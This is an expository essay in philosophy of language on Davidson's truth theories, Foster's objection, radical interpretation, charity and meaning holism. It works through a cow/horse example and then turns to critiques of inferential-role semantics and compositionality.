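Davidson's weaker test lets in some strange theorems. Snow is white and grass is green, so this T-sentence is true:

(S) "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

(S) does not tell anyone what "Snow is white" means. Davidson replied that we should judge the whole theory that produces (S), not (S) alone. The theory has to derive (S) from axioms for "snow" and "is white", and those axioms also affect what it derives about every other sentence containing these words. He thought it hard to see how a theory that produces (S) could be right about all of those sentences.

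Suppose a theory swaps snow with grass and white with green. On this theory "snow" refers to grass, "grass" refers to snow, "is white" is true of green things, and "is green" is true of white things. It does surprisingly well at first:

| Sentence | Its truth value | Condition the theory gives | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | grass is green | yes |
| Grass is green | true | snow is white | yes |
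| Snow is green | false | grass is white | no |
| Grass is white | false | snow is green | no |
| That is white (pointing at a snowball) | true | that is green | no |

The theory gives the right result for the first four sentences but not for the fifth. Ludwig explains that this was why Davidson emphasized words like "that" so much. A correct theory has to give the right result for anything a speaker might point to. A proxy function could pass this test by remapping "that" along with everything else, but it would not produce (S). If grass were the proxy for snow, "Snow is white" would be true if and only if grass was the proxy of something white, which still depends on the colour of snow.

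Davidson's reply works much less well for predicates that apply to exactly the same things. Suppose again that all and only the creatures with hearts have kidneys. A theory could then include an axiom that "has a heart" is true of something if and only if it has kidneys. It would still assign the right truth values to "Rex has a heart", "Nothing in this room has a heart" and "That has a heart", whatever the speaker pointed at. Sentences about belief might reveal the difference, because someone can believe that Rex has a heart without believing that he has kidneys. But Davidson did not yet know how to handle these sentences. In a language without them, checking truth values would not expose the wrong axiom.

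### T-sentences as laws

By the mid-1970s Davidson also required T-sentences to be lawlike, meaning that they had to hold for unobserved cases and for cases that could have happened but didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to "Schnee ist weiss", German for "Snow is white". If snow had been some other colour and grass had still been green, the German sentence would have been false. The T-sentence that links it to snow being white would still have held, but the one that links it to grass being green would not.

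The requirement also rules out the kidney axiom. If there had been a creature with a heart but no kidneys, "has a heart" would have been true of it. This assumes that people would still have used the phrase as they do now, since even the ordinary axiom would have failed if they had used "heart" for kidneys.

Some critics thought Davidson had given up his original aim, because lawlikeness involves more than matching truth values. He replied that only the truth theory itself had to avoid such notions, and that what an interpreter knows about the theory could include them.

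### Foster's objection

In 1976 John Foster described a truth theory that gets every truth value right and still gives the wrong meanings. *The Structure of Truth*, a review of Davidson's 1970 lectures of that name, adapts his example. The theory has the usual axiom for "snow" and this one for "is white":

"Is white" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is white and the earth moves.

The earth does move, so the extra words never change a truth value. The theory divides sentences into the right parts and gives the right result for "That is white" whatever the speaker points at. But it entails that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white and the earth moves, although the English sentence is not about the earth. According to the review, Davidson accepted that Foster had refuted his 1967 conjecture.

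Lawlikeness may exclude this axiom, since snow could presumably have been white on a motionless earth. But we can replace "the earth moves" with "2 + 2 = 4", which could not have been false. The new axiom holds in every possible case but still gives the wrong meaning.

The natural response is to require the simplest lawlike theory. Gabriel Segal, in a handbook article also called *Truth and Meaning*, thinks Davidson did require this, but regards the condition as unnecessary. He is mainly concerned with theorems such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white and either snow is black or snow is not black", which ordinary logic lets us prove from good axioms. We can exclude these by counting only theorems reached through a fixed, direct procedure, which he calls a canonical derivation. But this does not help with "2 + 2 = 4", because the extra words are already in the axiom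 and the most direct derivation will carry them into the theorem.

Requiring simplicity does exclude that axiom, since the theory is simpler without the arithmetic. But Ludwig doubts that even the simplest lawlike theory must give the right meanings, and an example from geometry suggests why. A polygon has three sides if and only if it has three angles, so an axiom that explains "three-sided" in terms of angles is as lawlike and as simple as one that explains it in terms of sides.

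### What a truth theory leaves out

Soames (1992) accepts that any theory can serve as a theory of meaning if knowing what it states would be enough to understand the language. He finds it hard to see how a truth theory could meet that standard. Someone could know (S) without knowing what "Snow is white" means. Even someone who knew the ordinary T-sentence would also have to know that it gives the sentence's meaning.

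Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig reply that the theory of meaning is a body of knowledge *about* the truth theory, not the truth theory itself. To use the small French theory, a person has to know its axioms, what they mean, and which derivations count. She also has to know that "is asleep" translates "dort", and likewise for the other expressions. She can then conclude from line 8 that the French sentence means that Anne is asleep and Luc is not singing. She could not do this with Foster's theory, because "is white and the earth moves" does not translate "is white". Davidson drew a similar distinction when he replied to Foster.

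This answers Foster's objection, but it brings back translation, which Tarski had assumed and Davidson had tried to do without. Ludwig accepts this because he thinks Davidson had two projects. One was to show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words, and for that it is fair to assume that we know what the words mean. The other was to explain what gives words their meanings, and the same assumption would make that explanation circular.

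Ludwig returned to the first project in a 2017 paper in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. Miguel Hoeltje had objected that someone could know what each axiom means as a whole without knowing what its separate words contribute. Ludwig answered by adding the grammar of the languages involved to what the person must know. But he conceded that all this knowledge helps only if the person already understands some language in which to state it.

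The review of Davidson's lectures proposes a different reply to Foster. English speakers follow a convention that "is white" applies to white things, and no convention of English involves the earth's motion. Foster's axiom follows from the convention only if we add astronomy. "2 + 2 = 4" fails in the same way, since it would have to come from arithmetic. Davidson relied on linguistic conventions in 1970, but by 1974 he wanted an account of meaning that used no unexplained linguistic notions, and a convention about what "is white" applies to is plainly such a notion.

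Paul Pietroski is more pessimistic. In *Fostering Liars* he argues that Foster's objection, combined with the paradox of "This sentence is not true", is fatal to Davidson's proposal. The paradox threatens any truth theory for a whole language that contains the word "true". Davidson admitted in 1967 that he had no serious answer to it, though he thought most of the interesting problems arose in parts of language that avoid the paradox.

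Even for those parts, Lepore and Ludwig's reply leaves Davidson's second project unfinished. An interpreter who does not yet know what any of the words mean cannot check whether an axiom translates them. She needs some other way to tell a good truth theory from one like Foster's, and her only evidence is what speakers do and what is happening around them.

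## How a speaker's whole pattern of belief can fix truth conditions

Davidson called this interpreter's task radical interpretation. She starts without knowing what a speaker means or what he believes, and has to work out both together. Davidson took the idea from Quine's radical translation but changed the goal. Quine's linguist writes a translation manual that matches Jungle sentences with English ones, whereas Davidson's interpreter builds a truth theory, which uses English to say how the world must be for each Jungle sentence to be true.

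### What the interpreter has to go on

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances. To hold a sentence true is to accept it, and an observer who doesn't understand a sentence can often still tell that someone accepts it. A visitor at a foreign religious service can tell that the congregation accepts the creed it is reciting, even if she doesn't know the language.

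The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Quine's "Gavagai" to show how she might get from such evidence to a T-sentence:

1. On Saturday at noon a speaker holds "Gavagai" true, and a rabbit is visible to him.
2. Speakers of the language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them.
3. "Gavagai" is true for a speaker at a time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.

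She gets from 1 to 2 by collecting more observations like the first. But the move from 2 to 3 goes from what people accept to what is true, so it works only if they are usually right about whether there is a rabbit in front of them.

An interpreter can't check what a speaker's words mean separately from what he believes, because the sentences he accepts depend on both. Suppose a man looks at a horse at dusk and says "That is a cow." He may mean cow by "cow" and have mistaken the animal. Or he may use "cow" for a wider range of animals that includes horses, in which case he is right. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief, and the interpreter sees only their combined effect. If she knew either what he believed or what he meant, she could work out the other, but she knows neither.

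Davidson's interpreter relies on the principle of charity, which has two parts. She assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent, which lets her look for words that behave like "and" and "not". She also assumes that he mostly believes what she would believe in his place, especially about things in plain view. Davidson later put more weight on the causes that speaker and interpreter share. He thought charity was necessary for interpretation, not a kindness or a guess about how clever people are. An interpreter who could find no consistency in what someone said and did would have no grounds for thinking that person had beliefs at all.

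Charity allows the interpreter to conclude that the speaker is wrong about some things. If the light was poor and the animal was far away, it makes more sense for her to say that he mistook a horse for a cow than to give his word an odd meaning, since she might well have made the same mistake herself.

### Eleven sentences about cows

N. L. Wilson, who introduced the principle of charity in 1959, proposed the simpler rule that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true (quoted in Jackman 2003, *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*). He meant the rule to explain what connects words to things, not only to guide interpreters. If we extend it from names to words like "cow", we can work through a small case by hand.

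Suppose a speaker holds eleven sentences true. Six are "That is a cow", each said of a different cow. The seventh is the same sentence, said of Dobbin, a horse he saw at dusk. The table lists the other four. We keep the meanings of all his other words fixed, so only the meanings of "cow" and "horse" remain to be determined. In fact, Jones rides only horses, and cows, unlike horses, chew the cud.

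| What the speaker holds true | "Cow" applies to cows, "horse" to horses | Dobbin added to "cow" | Dobbin moved from "horse" to "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| That is a cow (said of six cows) | 6 true | 6 true | 6 true |
| That is a cow (said of Dobbin) | false | true | true |
| No cow is a horse | true | false | true |
| Everything Jones rides is a horse | true | true | false |
| Jones rides Dobbin | true | true | true |
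| Every cow chews the cud | true | false | false |
| Total true | 10 | 9 | 9 |

No reading makes all eleven true. If Jones rides Dobbin and everything Jones rides is a horse, then Dobbin is a horse, and if no cow is a horse, Dobbin is not a cow. Wilson's rule picks the ordinary reading because it gives the speaker only one false belief.

Without the sentence about the cud, each reading makes nine of the remaining ten sentences true, so the rule no longer favours any of them. The speaker's belief about digestion therefore helped settle what "cow" applies to, although nobody would mention digestion if asked what he meant when he pointed at Dobbin. The facts about digestion matter too, because if horses chewed the cud, all three readings would make ten of the original eleven sentences true.

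This is a fairly strong form of holism, yet the sentence about Dobbin is false. The speaker's acceptance of it counted towards the meaning of "cow", like everything else he accepted, but the other sentences outweighed it. So a speaker can have false beliefs even if all his beliefs help to fix what his words mean.

His other beliefs make the mistake possible. If he held only the seven "That is a cow" sentences, we could make all seven true by interpreting "cow" to include Dobbin, and nothing would count against that interpretation. Jackman similarly concludes that, on Davidson's approach, nothing could explain how a creature with a single concept ever applied it wrongly.

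Meaning can also stay the same when belief changes. Suppose one of the six cows is called Daisy, and the speaker stops accepting that she is a cow. The ordinary reading now makes nine of his ten sentences true, and the two readings that include Dobbin make eight true. He has changed his mind about Daisy, but we have no new reason to reinterpret "cow".

### Many patterns of belief, one meaning

The cow example fits Jackman's reading of Davidson as a holist in foundational semantics and an atomist in descriptive semantics. The foundational question is why "cow" applies to the things it does, and the answer includes the speaker's beliefs about Jones, Dobbin and the cud. The descriptive question is what "cow" applies to, and the answer is cows. A truth theory needs only the descriptive answer. It can define "brown cow" as applying to whatever is both brown and a cow, without mentioning how either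 word came to have its extension.

The extensions of different words still constrain one another. In the third reading, putting Dobbin in the extension of "cow" meant taking him out of the extension of "horse" to keep "No cow is a horse" true. Jackman gives the example of a speaker who believes that nothing is both brown and ochre. For this speaker, what "ochre" applies to helps determine what "brown" applies to. But once we have settled both extensions, whether "That is brown" is true depends on the colour of the thing he points at, and its truth condition does not involve ochre.

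Critics of holism often assume that if meaning depends on all of a person's beliefs, any change in those beliefs must change what the person means. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, calls this conclusion the instability thesis and argues that it does not follow. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but one more point on a quiz will usually leave the grade unchanged. Similarly, a rule like Wilson's uses a speaker's whole set of beliefs to assign each word an extension, but many different sets of beliefs lead to the same extensions. Jackman calls holism moderate if it treats the function from beliefs to meanings as many-to-one, and radical if it treats it as one-to-one, so that every difference in belief makes a difference in meaning.

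A belief can help fix truth conditions even if changing it has no immediate effect. Similarly, a quiz can count towards a student's grade this term without changing it, and the same quiz might have decided the grade in a closer case. The cud sentence is like the quiz. If the speaker had never seen Dobbin, removing the cud sentence would not have brought the two readings that include him level with the ordinary one.

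Moderate holism also makes disagreement easier to understand. Peter thinks that elephants are afraid of mice and Mary does not. On radical holism, they mean different things by "elephants", so they are not disagreeing about the same animals. On moderate holism, elephants are probably the set of things that makes most of Peter's elephant beliefs true, and most of Mary's too. Peter can therefore accept, and Mary reject, a sentence that has the same truth condition for both, and at least one of them is wrong.

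A holist who wants to show that meaning is unstable therefore has to argue that the function is one-to-one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackman doubts that anyone could do this without a substantial account of how use determines meaning. One such account would identify a word's meaning with all the inferences a person makes with it.

The cow example is also a counterexample to the argument that holism leaves nothing for the world to make true or false. The meaning of "cow" depends on all eleven sentences, but "That is a cow", said of Dobbin, still has a truth condition that concerns only whether Dobbin is a cow. Other forms of holism may not allow sentences to have such truth conditions.

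It is less clear how much of this Davidson himself believed. Jackman admits that his account of charity sometimes suits "the Davidsonian" better than it suits Davidson, and that both Davidson and Quine entertained the instability thesis. In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas quotes Davidson's modest-sounding remark that his holism was "mainly a logical constraint", but thinks that the best development of Davidson's ideas leads to a much more far-reaching holism. As Jackman acknowledges, Davidson denied that someone could have only one concept, so in that sense he was plainly not an atomist. But his reason was his view of how words get their extensions, which did not require him to make any other concept part of the meaning of "cow".

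### Why counting truths is too simple

An obvious flaw in Wilson's rule is that a speaker can turn a mistake into a truth by repeating it. Suppose the speaker sees Dobbin on two more evenings and says "That is a cow" each time. He now holds thirteen sentences true. The ordinary reading still makes only ten of them true, while both readings that include Dobbin make eleven true, so the rule now ranks those readings above the ordinary one.

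Critics of charity have used similar cases. Someone who always takes salamanders for lizards might seem to mean *lizard or salamander* by "lizard". Someone who says "It's raining" whenever an air conditioner drips on him might seem to mean something by "rain" that includes the drips.

Jackman replies that charity should give more weight to some beliefs than to others. The speaker also believes that all lizards are reptiles, and thinks he means by "lizard" what zoologists mean. Counting salamanders, which are amphibians, as lizards would make these beliefs false, and he holds them much more firmly than his opinion about an animal under a log. Similarly, most people are surer that rain doesn't come from air conditioners than they are about any particular drop of water.

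In his 2003 paper, Jackman measures this weight by entrenchment. One belief is more entrenched than another if a person who learned that one of them was false would keep the first and drop the second. A farmer who learned that either his claim about the animal at dusk or his belief that no cow is a horse was false would surely drop the claim about the animal. This favours the ordinary reading no matter how many evenings he makes the mistake. The belief about the cud therefore matters less than it did in the simple count, since the ordinary reading would now be favoured without it.

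A more basic reason not to count beliefs is that each one commits the speaker to infinitely many others, so the totals are meaningless if we include them all. Anyone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. Jackman therefore replaces counting with the rule that an interpretation should make true the most entrenched set of commitments that can all be true together. These commitments include things people would accept if asked but have never thought about, such as that their beds won't turn to oatmeal in the night.

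Tyler Burge's case is harder. A patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only joints. Most people would say that his belief is about arthritis and is false. But we could make his belief true by taking "arthritis" to cover a wider set of diseases, which Jackman calls "tharthritis". The reply about lizards seems to work here too, because the patient presumably takes himself to mean by "arthritis" what his doctor means. The reply less clearly covers Saul Kripke's case, in which everything a person believes about Gödel is false of Gödel and true of somebody else. Perhaps this person also assumes that he uses the name for the same person others do. This would save the principle, but it would let beliefs *about* reference help determine what a name refers to.

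Quine and Davidson also used charity somewhat differently from Wilson. In his mature work, Quine advised translators to "save the obvious": if everyone in a community would accept a sentence without hesitation, its translation should be an obvious truth. This advice gives little guidance on words that appear mostly in less obvious beliefs. Davidson combined two aims, making a speaker's beliefs true and making them rational. Jackman thinks he should have kept these apart, because interpreters also rely on assumptions about rationality to work out which sentences a person holds true, whereas Wilson's principle takes those sentences as given and assigns meanings to their words.

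### Fodor and Lepore's criticism

Fodor and Lepore attacked Davidson's case for holism in their 1992 book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*. One of their targets was his explanation of why a truth theory should not entail that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson thought that such a theory would prove wrong when applied to the rest of the language. Fodor and Lepore replied that compositionality, the way the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their words, excluded the theory and that holism was irrelevant.

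Compositionality can't do this alone. The theory that swapped snow with grass and white with green was also compositional, and the sentence "That is white", said of a snowball, showed that it was wrong. Compositionality explains why an error in the axiom for "white" affects this sentence, but we need evidence about the sentence to detect the error. Atomists can accept this, however, because it is a point about evidence, and they agree that we test theories as wholes.

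They also asked why the facts about meaning should be limited to what the radical interpreter could discover. She knows nothing about the speaker's language and very little about his mind, whereas children may be born with expectations about what words are likely to mean, and working linguists know a good deal about other languages. Fodor returned to this question in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a review in the London Review of Books. He imagined a language that people used only for evaluating inferences, and saw no obvious reason why an outsider should be able to learn it.

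Davidson's answer starts from communication and the idea that speakers are by nature people whom others can interpret. But Ludwig points out that Davidson needs a very strong version of this premise, that any speaker can in principle interpret any other speaker in any environment. Combined with the principle of charity, this would imply that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings and that meaning includes only what an interpreter could recover from behaviour. Ludwig and Lepore prefer a weaker principle. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* also argues that the radical interpreter cannot reach her goal with the data she has. If so, Davidson has not shown that the evidence he allowed is enough to fix what people mean.

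Piers Rawling describes radical interpretation as a conceptual exercise rather than a manual for field linguists. This answers the complaint that real linguists do not work this way, but not the complaint about limits on the data, because a conceptual exercise can also leave something out.

The compatibility of holism with truth conditions does not depend on the outcome. If what a speaker means also depends on facts the interpreter can't see, such as the history of his words or the structure of his brain, we would have to add those facts to the eleven sentences. The meaning of "cow" would then depend on even more than before, but the function could still be many-to-one. There can also be a best interpretation even if no one is able to work it out. Davidson could not have said this so easily, since he held that behaviour can reveal all there is to meaning.

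Fodor and Lepore also objected to charity. They thought it had no use in a theory of meaning, and so could not support a conclusion about holism. Other critics, such as Alvin Goldman, have pointed out that we often have good reason to attribute false or inconsistent beliefs to people. Jackman replies to Goldman that charity applies to what a startled hiker means by "bear", not to what he believes on meeting one. On this view, the hiker can be wrong about the bear he meets if that fits better with the rest of what he accepts. This answers Goldman, but Fodor can still say that something other than charity gives "bear" its meaning.

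Fodor proposed that "cow" means cow because of a lawful connection between cows and the concept, on which any other connections depend. Horses at dusk sometimes cause people to think of cows, but only because cows do. If cows stopped having this effect, horses at dusk would stop too, but cows would still have it even if horses at dusk did not. This explains the speaker's mistake about Dobbin without mentioning Jones or the cud. Jackman objects that the account fits "cow" better than words such as "unless", "of" and "quickly", which don't seem to mean anything apart from other words. He also thinks that no causal theory has found a convincing way to keep mistakes out of a word's extension. Fodor would have disputed that, and the cow example doesn't settle the matter. It shows that a holist *can* allow for error, but an atomist may be able to as well. If Fodor and Lepore are right about charity,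 Davidson loses an argument for holism, but the example still shows that a sentence can have a truth condition if holism is true.

### When readings tie

Besides the three readings in the table, we could take "cow" to apply only to the six cows the speaker pointed at, or to all cows and all sheep, since sheep also chew the cud. Each of these makes ten of the eleven sentences true, as many as the ordinary reading. They differ over whether "That is a cow" would be true of a sheep, so we can't tell from only eleven sentences whether it would be.

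These ties have a limited effect on the original eleven sentences. Putting Dobbin in the extension of "cow" makes the cud sentence false, along with at least one of "No cow is a horse" and "Everything Jones rides is a horse", so such a reading makes at most nine of the eleven true. Every reading that makes ten true leaves Dobbin out, so the sentence about him is false on all of them.

A real speaker has many more beliefs, which would break most of these ties. For example, he would deny that a sheep is a cow. Jackman also mentions the assumption that cows form a natural kind, which counts against a reading on which "cow" applies to only six animals. It also counts against "all cows except Daisy". That reading scores as well as "all cows" in the simple count after the speaker gives up his belief that Daisy is a cow, but nobody takes the cows without Daisy to be a natural kind.

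Without the cud sentence, the original three readings tie in a more serious way. Seven sentences are true on all of them, but each reading makes a different one of the remaining three false. If nothing else breaks the tie, there may be no fact about whether the speaker was wrong about Dobbin. Weighing beliefs by how entrenched they are will usually break it, but not always. Jackman notes that a person might be disposed to give up A to save B, B to save C, and C to save A. He thinks such cases are harmless as long as we would also, intuitively, be unsure what the person meant. So holism does leave some sentences without a settled truth value, but it would leave every sentence without one only if ties affected everything the speaker says.

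Some ties between interpretations affect every word at once. If we stop holding the speaker's other words fixed, a proxy function can remap the whole language, and the new interpretation scores exactly as well as the original. Davidson accepted that several theories would always fit a speaker equally well. He compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and took meaning to be the structure that all the theories share. The comparison suits proxy functions, which leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged, just as 0°C and 32°F are the same temperature. It does not suit the tie over Dobbin, where the speaker said something true on one reading and false on another. Nor would it suit a case in which an interpreter gave a sentence an incompatible truth condition and compensated elsewhere in her theory.

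The rule also produces a tie when two interpretations give a word the same extension but different meanings. It compares only extensions, so counting true beliefs can't tell us whether a speaker's word means "creature with a heart" or "creature with kidneys". Charity has to be supplemented here with something like Davidson's requirement that T-sentences hold as laws. In his 1999 paper, Jackman allows that we may have to add finer-grained "conceptions" to truth conditions to handle reports of what people believe. He thinks these can be holistic too, and that we can compare two people's conceptions by counting the beliefs with the same truth conditions that they share.

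### Whether "holding true" is already a semantic notion

The interpreter describes her evidence by saying that people hold sentences *true*. According to Simon Evnine, the method's rule is that she may use semantic concepts to describe what she is trying to confirm, but not to describe her evidence. "Holding true" seems to break this rule, and if it does, Davidson's explanation of meaning assumes part of what it was supposed to explain.

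The introduction to Argumenta's volume on Davidson concedes that holding a sentence true is a semantic attitude, but replies that an interpreter can know that someone has this attitude before she has interpreted anything, because she doesn't need to know which truth the person takes the sentence to express. The visitor at the religious service can know that the congregation accepts the creed without knowing whether it mentions God, the harvest or the king. The interpreter's evidence therefore contains one general semantic notion but not the meanings of particular sentences, which she is trying to find.

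Whether this is good enough depends on the explanation's purpose. Fodor wanted to say in entirely non-semantic terms why "cow" means cow, and an account that relies on holding true cannot do that. But Rawling notes that Davidson thought concepts like meaning and belief could not be reduced to anything more basic, and hoped instead to clarify them by showing how they relate to one another and to the evidence for applying them. Jackman adds that the central idea of the older tradition to which Fodor belonged was that words represent things, and that this idea did not require the relation between them to be non-semantic. He points out that Fodor and Lepore put the word "nonsemantic" in brackets in their own statement of the view.

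Davidson still has to assume that the speaker accepts the eleven sentences and is not just producing them. A trained parrot could say "That is a cow" in front of the same seven animals, and Wilson's rule would give its word an extension. Most people would deny that the parrot had made a mistake about Dobbin, because they doubt that it believes anything about him. We can use charity to work out what a believer's words apply to, but we need some other way to decide whether a speaker has beliefs at all.

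## Why identifying meaning with total inferential role causes trouble for truth

In the cow example, the speaker could give up his belief about Daisy and still mean the same thing by "cow", because many different sets of beliefs gave the word the same extension. Some holists rule this out because they identify what a person means by a word with the word's place in all of that person's thinking. On their view, any change in that place changes the word's meaning.

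This approach is usually called inferential-role semantics. The inferential role of "cow" includes the inferences from "Daisy is a cow" to "Daisy is an animal" and to "Daisy chews the cud", and the inference from "Daisy moos and gives milk" to "Daisy is a cow". A theorist who identifies meaning with total role counts all of these inferences as part of the word's meaning, however trivial. Gilbert Harman defended a version of the view in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* quotes his claim that what our words mean "depends on everything we believe". Hartry Field, in 1977, and Block, in the 1980s, treated inferential role as only one of two parts of meaning.

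Much of the view's appeal comes from psychology. Someone may know that Cicero was a Roman orator without knowing that Tully was one, even though both names refer to the same man. The names' shared reference can't explain why this person says yes when asked whether Cicero was an orator and no when asked whether Tully was, but the inferences the person draws with each name can. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, looked for an approach to meaning that would suit cognitive science.

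The usual argument for counting every inference relies on Quine's criticism of analyticity to make molecularism look unstable. Block describes another argument, based on functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. Suppose pain makes one person say "damn" and another say "darn". The difference can affect how they think, since a person can have a policy of saying one and not the other. Their pains then have different effects, as do their desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires. If we define each state by its place in the whole mind, these two people have no mental states in common.

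### Disagreeing about the same thing

Suppose Ann accepts "Dogs are good pets" and Ben rejects it. If meaning is total inferential role, they mean different things by "dog" and "pet", as Peter and Mary did by "elephants" on radical holism. Ben then rejects a different proposition from the one Ann accepts, and both could be right. Block's Bernini example showed the same problem for one person who changes her mind.

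Reasoning also becomes hard to explain. Suppose Ann knows that every animal in the barn is a goat and that Billy is an animal in the barn, and concludes for the first time that Billy is a goat. Her inference is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, which requires "goat" to mean the same thing throughout. On this view, however, accepting the conclusion adds to the role of "goat" and so changes its meaning. She has in effect equivocated, like someone who argues that a river has two banks, that banks lend money, and that the river therefore has two lenders. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she could repeat the inference afterwards with the new meaning, but that isn't how she reached the conclusion.

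Harman and Block replied that we should think of meanings as more or less similar, not just as the same or different. Block compares this to replacing plain belief with degrees of belief. Someone who is 99% sure of each of a hundred independent statements should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true. If we could only say that she believes or disbelieves things, she would seem to believe each statement while disbelieving the whole list, a puzzle that degrees of belief remove. But Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity in meaning are or how they relate.

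It is also hard to say what makes two meanings similar. A strict holist can't explain the similarity by saying that Ann and Ben share most of their beliefs about dogs. They share the belief that dogs are mammals, for example, only if they mean the same thing by "mammal", which a strict holist denies. Pelletier, in *Holism and Compositionality*, argues that our only evidence that two people's meanings for "democracy" are similar enough for them to communicate is that they seem to understand each other, which the similarity was supposed to explain. For some words, people's beliefs aren't even similar. Someone who has never visited Omaha may share almost none of a lifelong resident's associations with its name.

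Even a good measure of similarity in meaning would not by itself show that two people disagree. "The hill is 300 metres high" and "The hill is 301 metres high" are very similar in meaning, but if one person accepts the first and another rejects the second, both may be right.

David Lewis's proposal does better here. Suppose three inferences, A, B and C, are closely tied to the meaning of "if". Lewis would let "if" stand for whatever relation fits most of them, so accepting any two is enough. One person can accept A and B while another accepts B and C, and both can mean the same thing by "if" even though they disagree about A and C. Block notes a risk that more than one relation will fit. The proposal works because it lets several roles yield one meaning, which makes it closer to Jackman's moderate holism than to the view that every difference in role is a difference in meaning.

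Akeel Bilgrami appeals to context to explain how people with different beliefs can mean the same thing. People's beliefs about sugar vary a great deal, but when a host offers a guest sugar for her coffee, only a few of them matter, such as that it is sweet and dissolves. Host and guest probably share those, so they mean the same thing by "sugar" on that occasion. This works less well when people disagree, because the disputed belief is relevant but not shared. Bilgrami can leave it out by counting only what both parties accept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the resulting content is less useful for explaining behaviour, since how people act in an argument depends partly on their opinions about the point at issue.

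Robert Brandom ties meaning to the inferences a community endorses, or to the ones people *should* make, whether or not they do, rather than to the inferences an individual makes. Ann and Ben can then mean the same thing by "dog" because they belong to the same community. But experts change their minds about something every day, and if the meanings of all words depend on one another, every word would change its meaning daily. The inferences people should make are more stable, though not completely. If these include every inference that never leads from a truth to a falsehood, one of them might be from "this is gold" to "this is worth less per ounce than platinum". A rise in the price of gold could make that inference bad and so change the meaning of "gold", but nobody needs to know when the sentence "Susan loves gold" was written to understand it.

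The encyclopedia's 2026 revision finds problems with each of these replies but suggests that holists can combine them. For example, context could narrow down which beliefs matter, and similarity could account for the remaining differences.

A holist about what *fixes* meaning needs these replies only if every difference in a person's beliefs changes what she means. Michael Dummett argued that on a holistic view nobody could learn part of a language without mastering all of it, and this part of the objection still applies in a weaker form. If beliefs only fix extensions, a child doesn't need all of an adult's beliefs to mean cow by "cow", but she may need a fair number of them. Until she has them, there may be no fact about whether her word also covers horses.

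### Pet fish and brown cows

Fodor and Lepore's second objection concerns how words combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines compositionality as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what it means. In symbols:

*m*(*F*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)) = *G*(*m*(*e*₁), …, *m*(*e*ₖ))

Here *F* is a grammatical rule that combines the expressions *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, *m* gives the meaning of an expression, and *G* is the matching rule for combining their meanings. If meanings are extensions, *G* is easy to state for "pet fish". The phrase applies to whatever is in both the set of pets and the set of fish.

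Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argued that inferential roles don't combine in this way:

1. Meanings are compositional.
2. Inferential roles are not. People infer "it weighs less than three ounces" from "it is a pet fish", but not from "it is a pet" or from "it is a fish".
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

Their other example is that someone can think brown cows are dangerous without thinking that brown things in general are, or that cows are. McCullagh points out that the objection doesn't apply to theorists who count only analytic inferences as part of meaning. They can infer "animal" from "brown cow" by way of "cow", and treat the danger as an opinion about brown cows that has no bearing on what the words mean. But if Quine was right, no principled line separates analytic inferences from the rest. Block's reply, *Holism, Hyper-analyticity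 and Hyper-compositionality* (1993), presents the problem as an inconsistent triad of inferential-role semantics, compositionality and the rejection of the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

Block tries to keep all three by allowing conditional inferences into the roles of single words:

1. The role of "pet" includes the inference from "it is a pet" to "if it is a fish, it weighs less than three ounces".
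2. "It is a pet fish" implies "it is a pet" and "it is a fish".
3. From "it is a pet", we get "if it is a fish, it weighs less than three ounces".
4. Together with "it is a fish", this gives "it weighs less than three ounces".

The inference about pet fish now follows from the roles of the two words. A critic could object that the conditional inference is really about pet fish and doesn't belong in the role of "pet". But Block replies that a holist includes every inference in a word's role, so this objection assumes that holism is false.

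This reply seems right, but it means that compositionality explains less about how people understand new phrases, which was Davidson's starting point too. On Block's account, what "pet" means to someone already includes how she would reason about pet fish. If she later learns that many people keep large carp and stops drawing the inference about weight, the meanings of "pet" and "fish" change along with the meaning of the phrase.

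Pelletier separates two ideas of compositionality that help to explain why the argument is so hard to settle. On the building-block idea, a whole contains only material from its parts. On the functional idea, the same parts combined in the same way must always give the same result, but that result may include material that was in none of the parts. The role of "pet fish" could then include the inference about weight even if the roles of "pet" and "fish" did not. Total roles satisfy the functional requirement almost automatically, because it fails only if replacing a word with an exact synonym changes the meaning of the phrase, and hardly any words have exact synonyms if meaning is total role.

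Brandom gives up compositionality for a weaker condition. He argues that expressions at each level of complexity get their meanings from all the expressions at the level below, not only from their own parts. He calls such a semantics recursive and thinks it is enough to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences. He may be right that people can learn such a language, though it might be harder to learn than a compositional one.

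Pagin (1997), in *Is Compositionality Compatible with Holism*, considers three apparent conflicts between compositionality and holism and argues that each has an acceptable solution. The first is about order, since compositionality seems to start from the parts and holism from the whole. The second is about when two meanings are the same, and therefore about communication. The third is about how people understand new sentences and learn a language. Pagin thinks we have good reason to want both principles.

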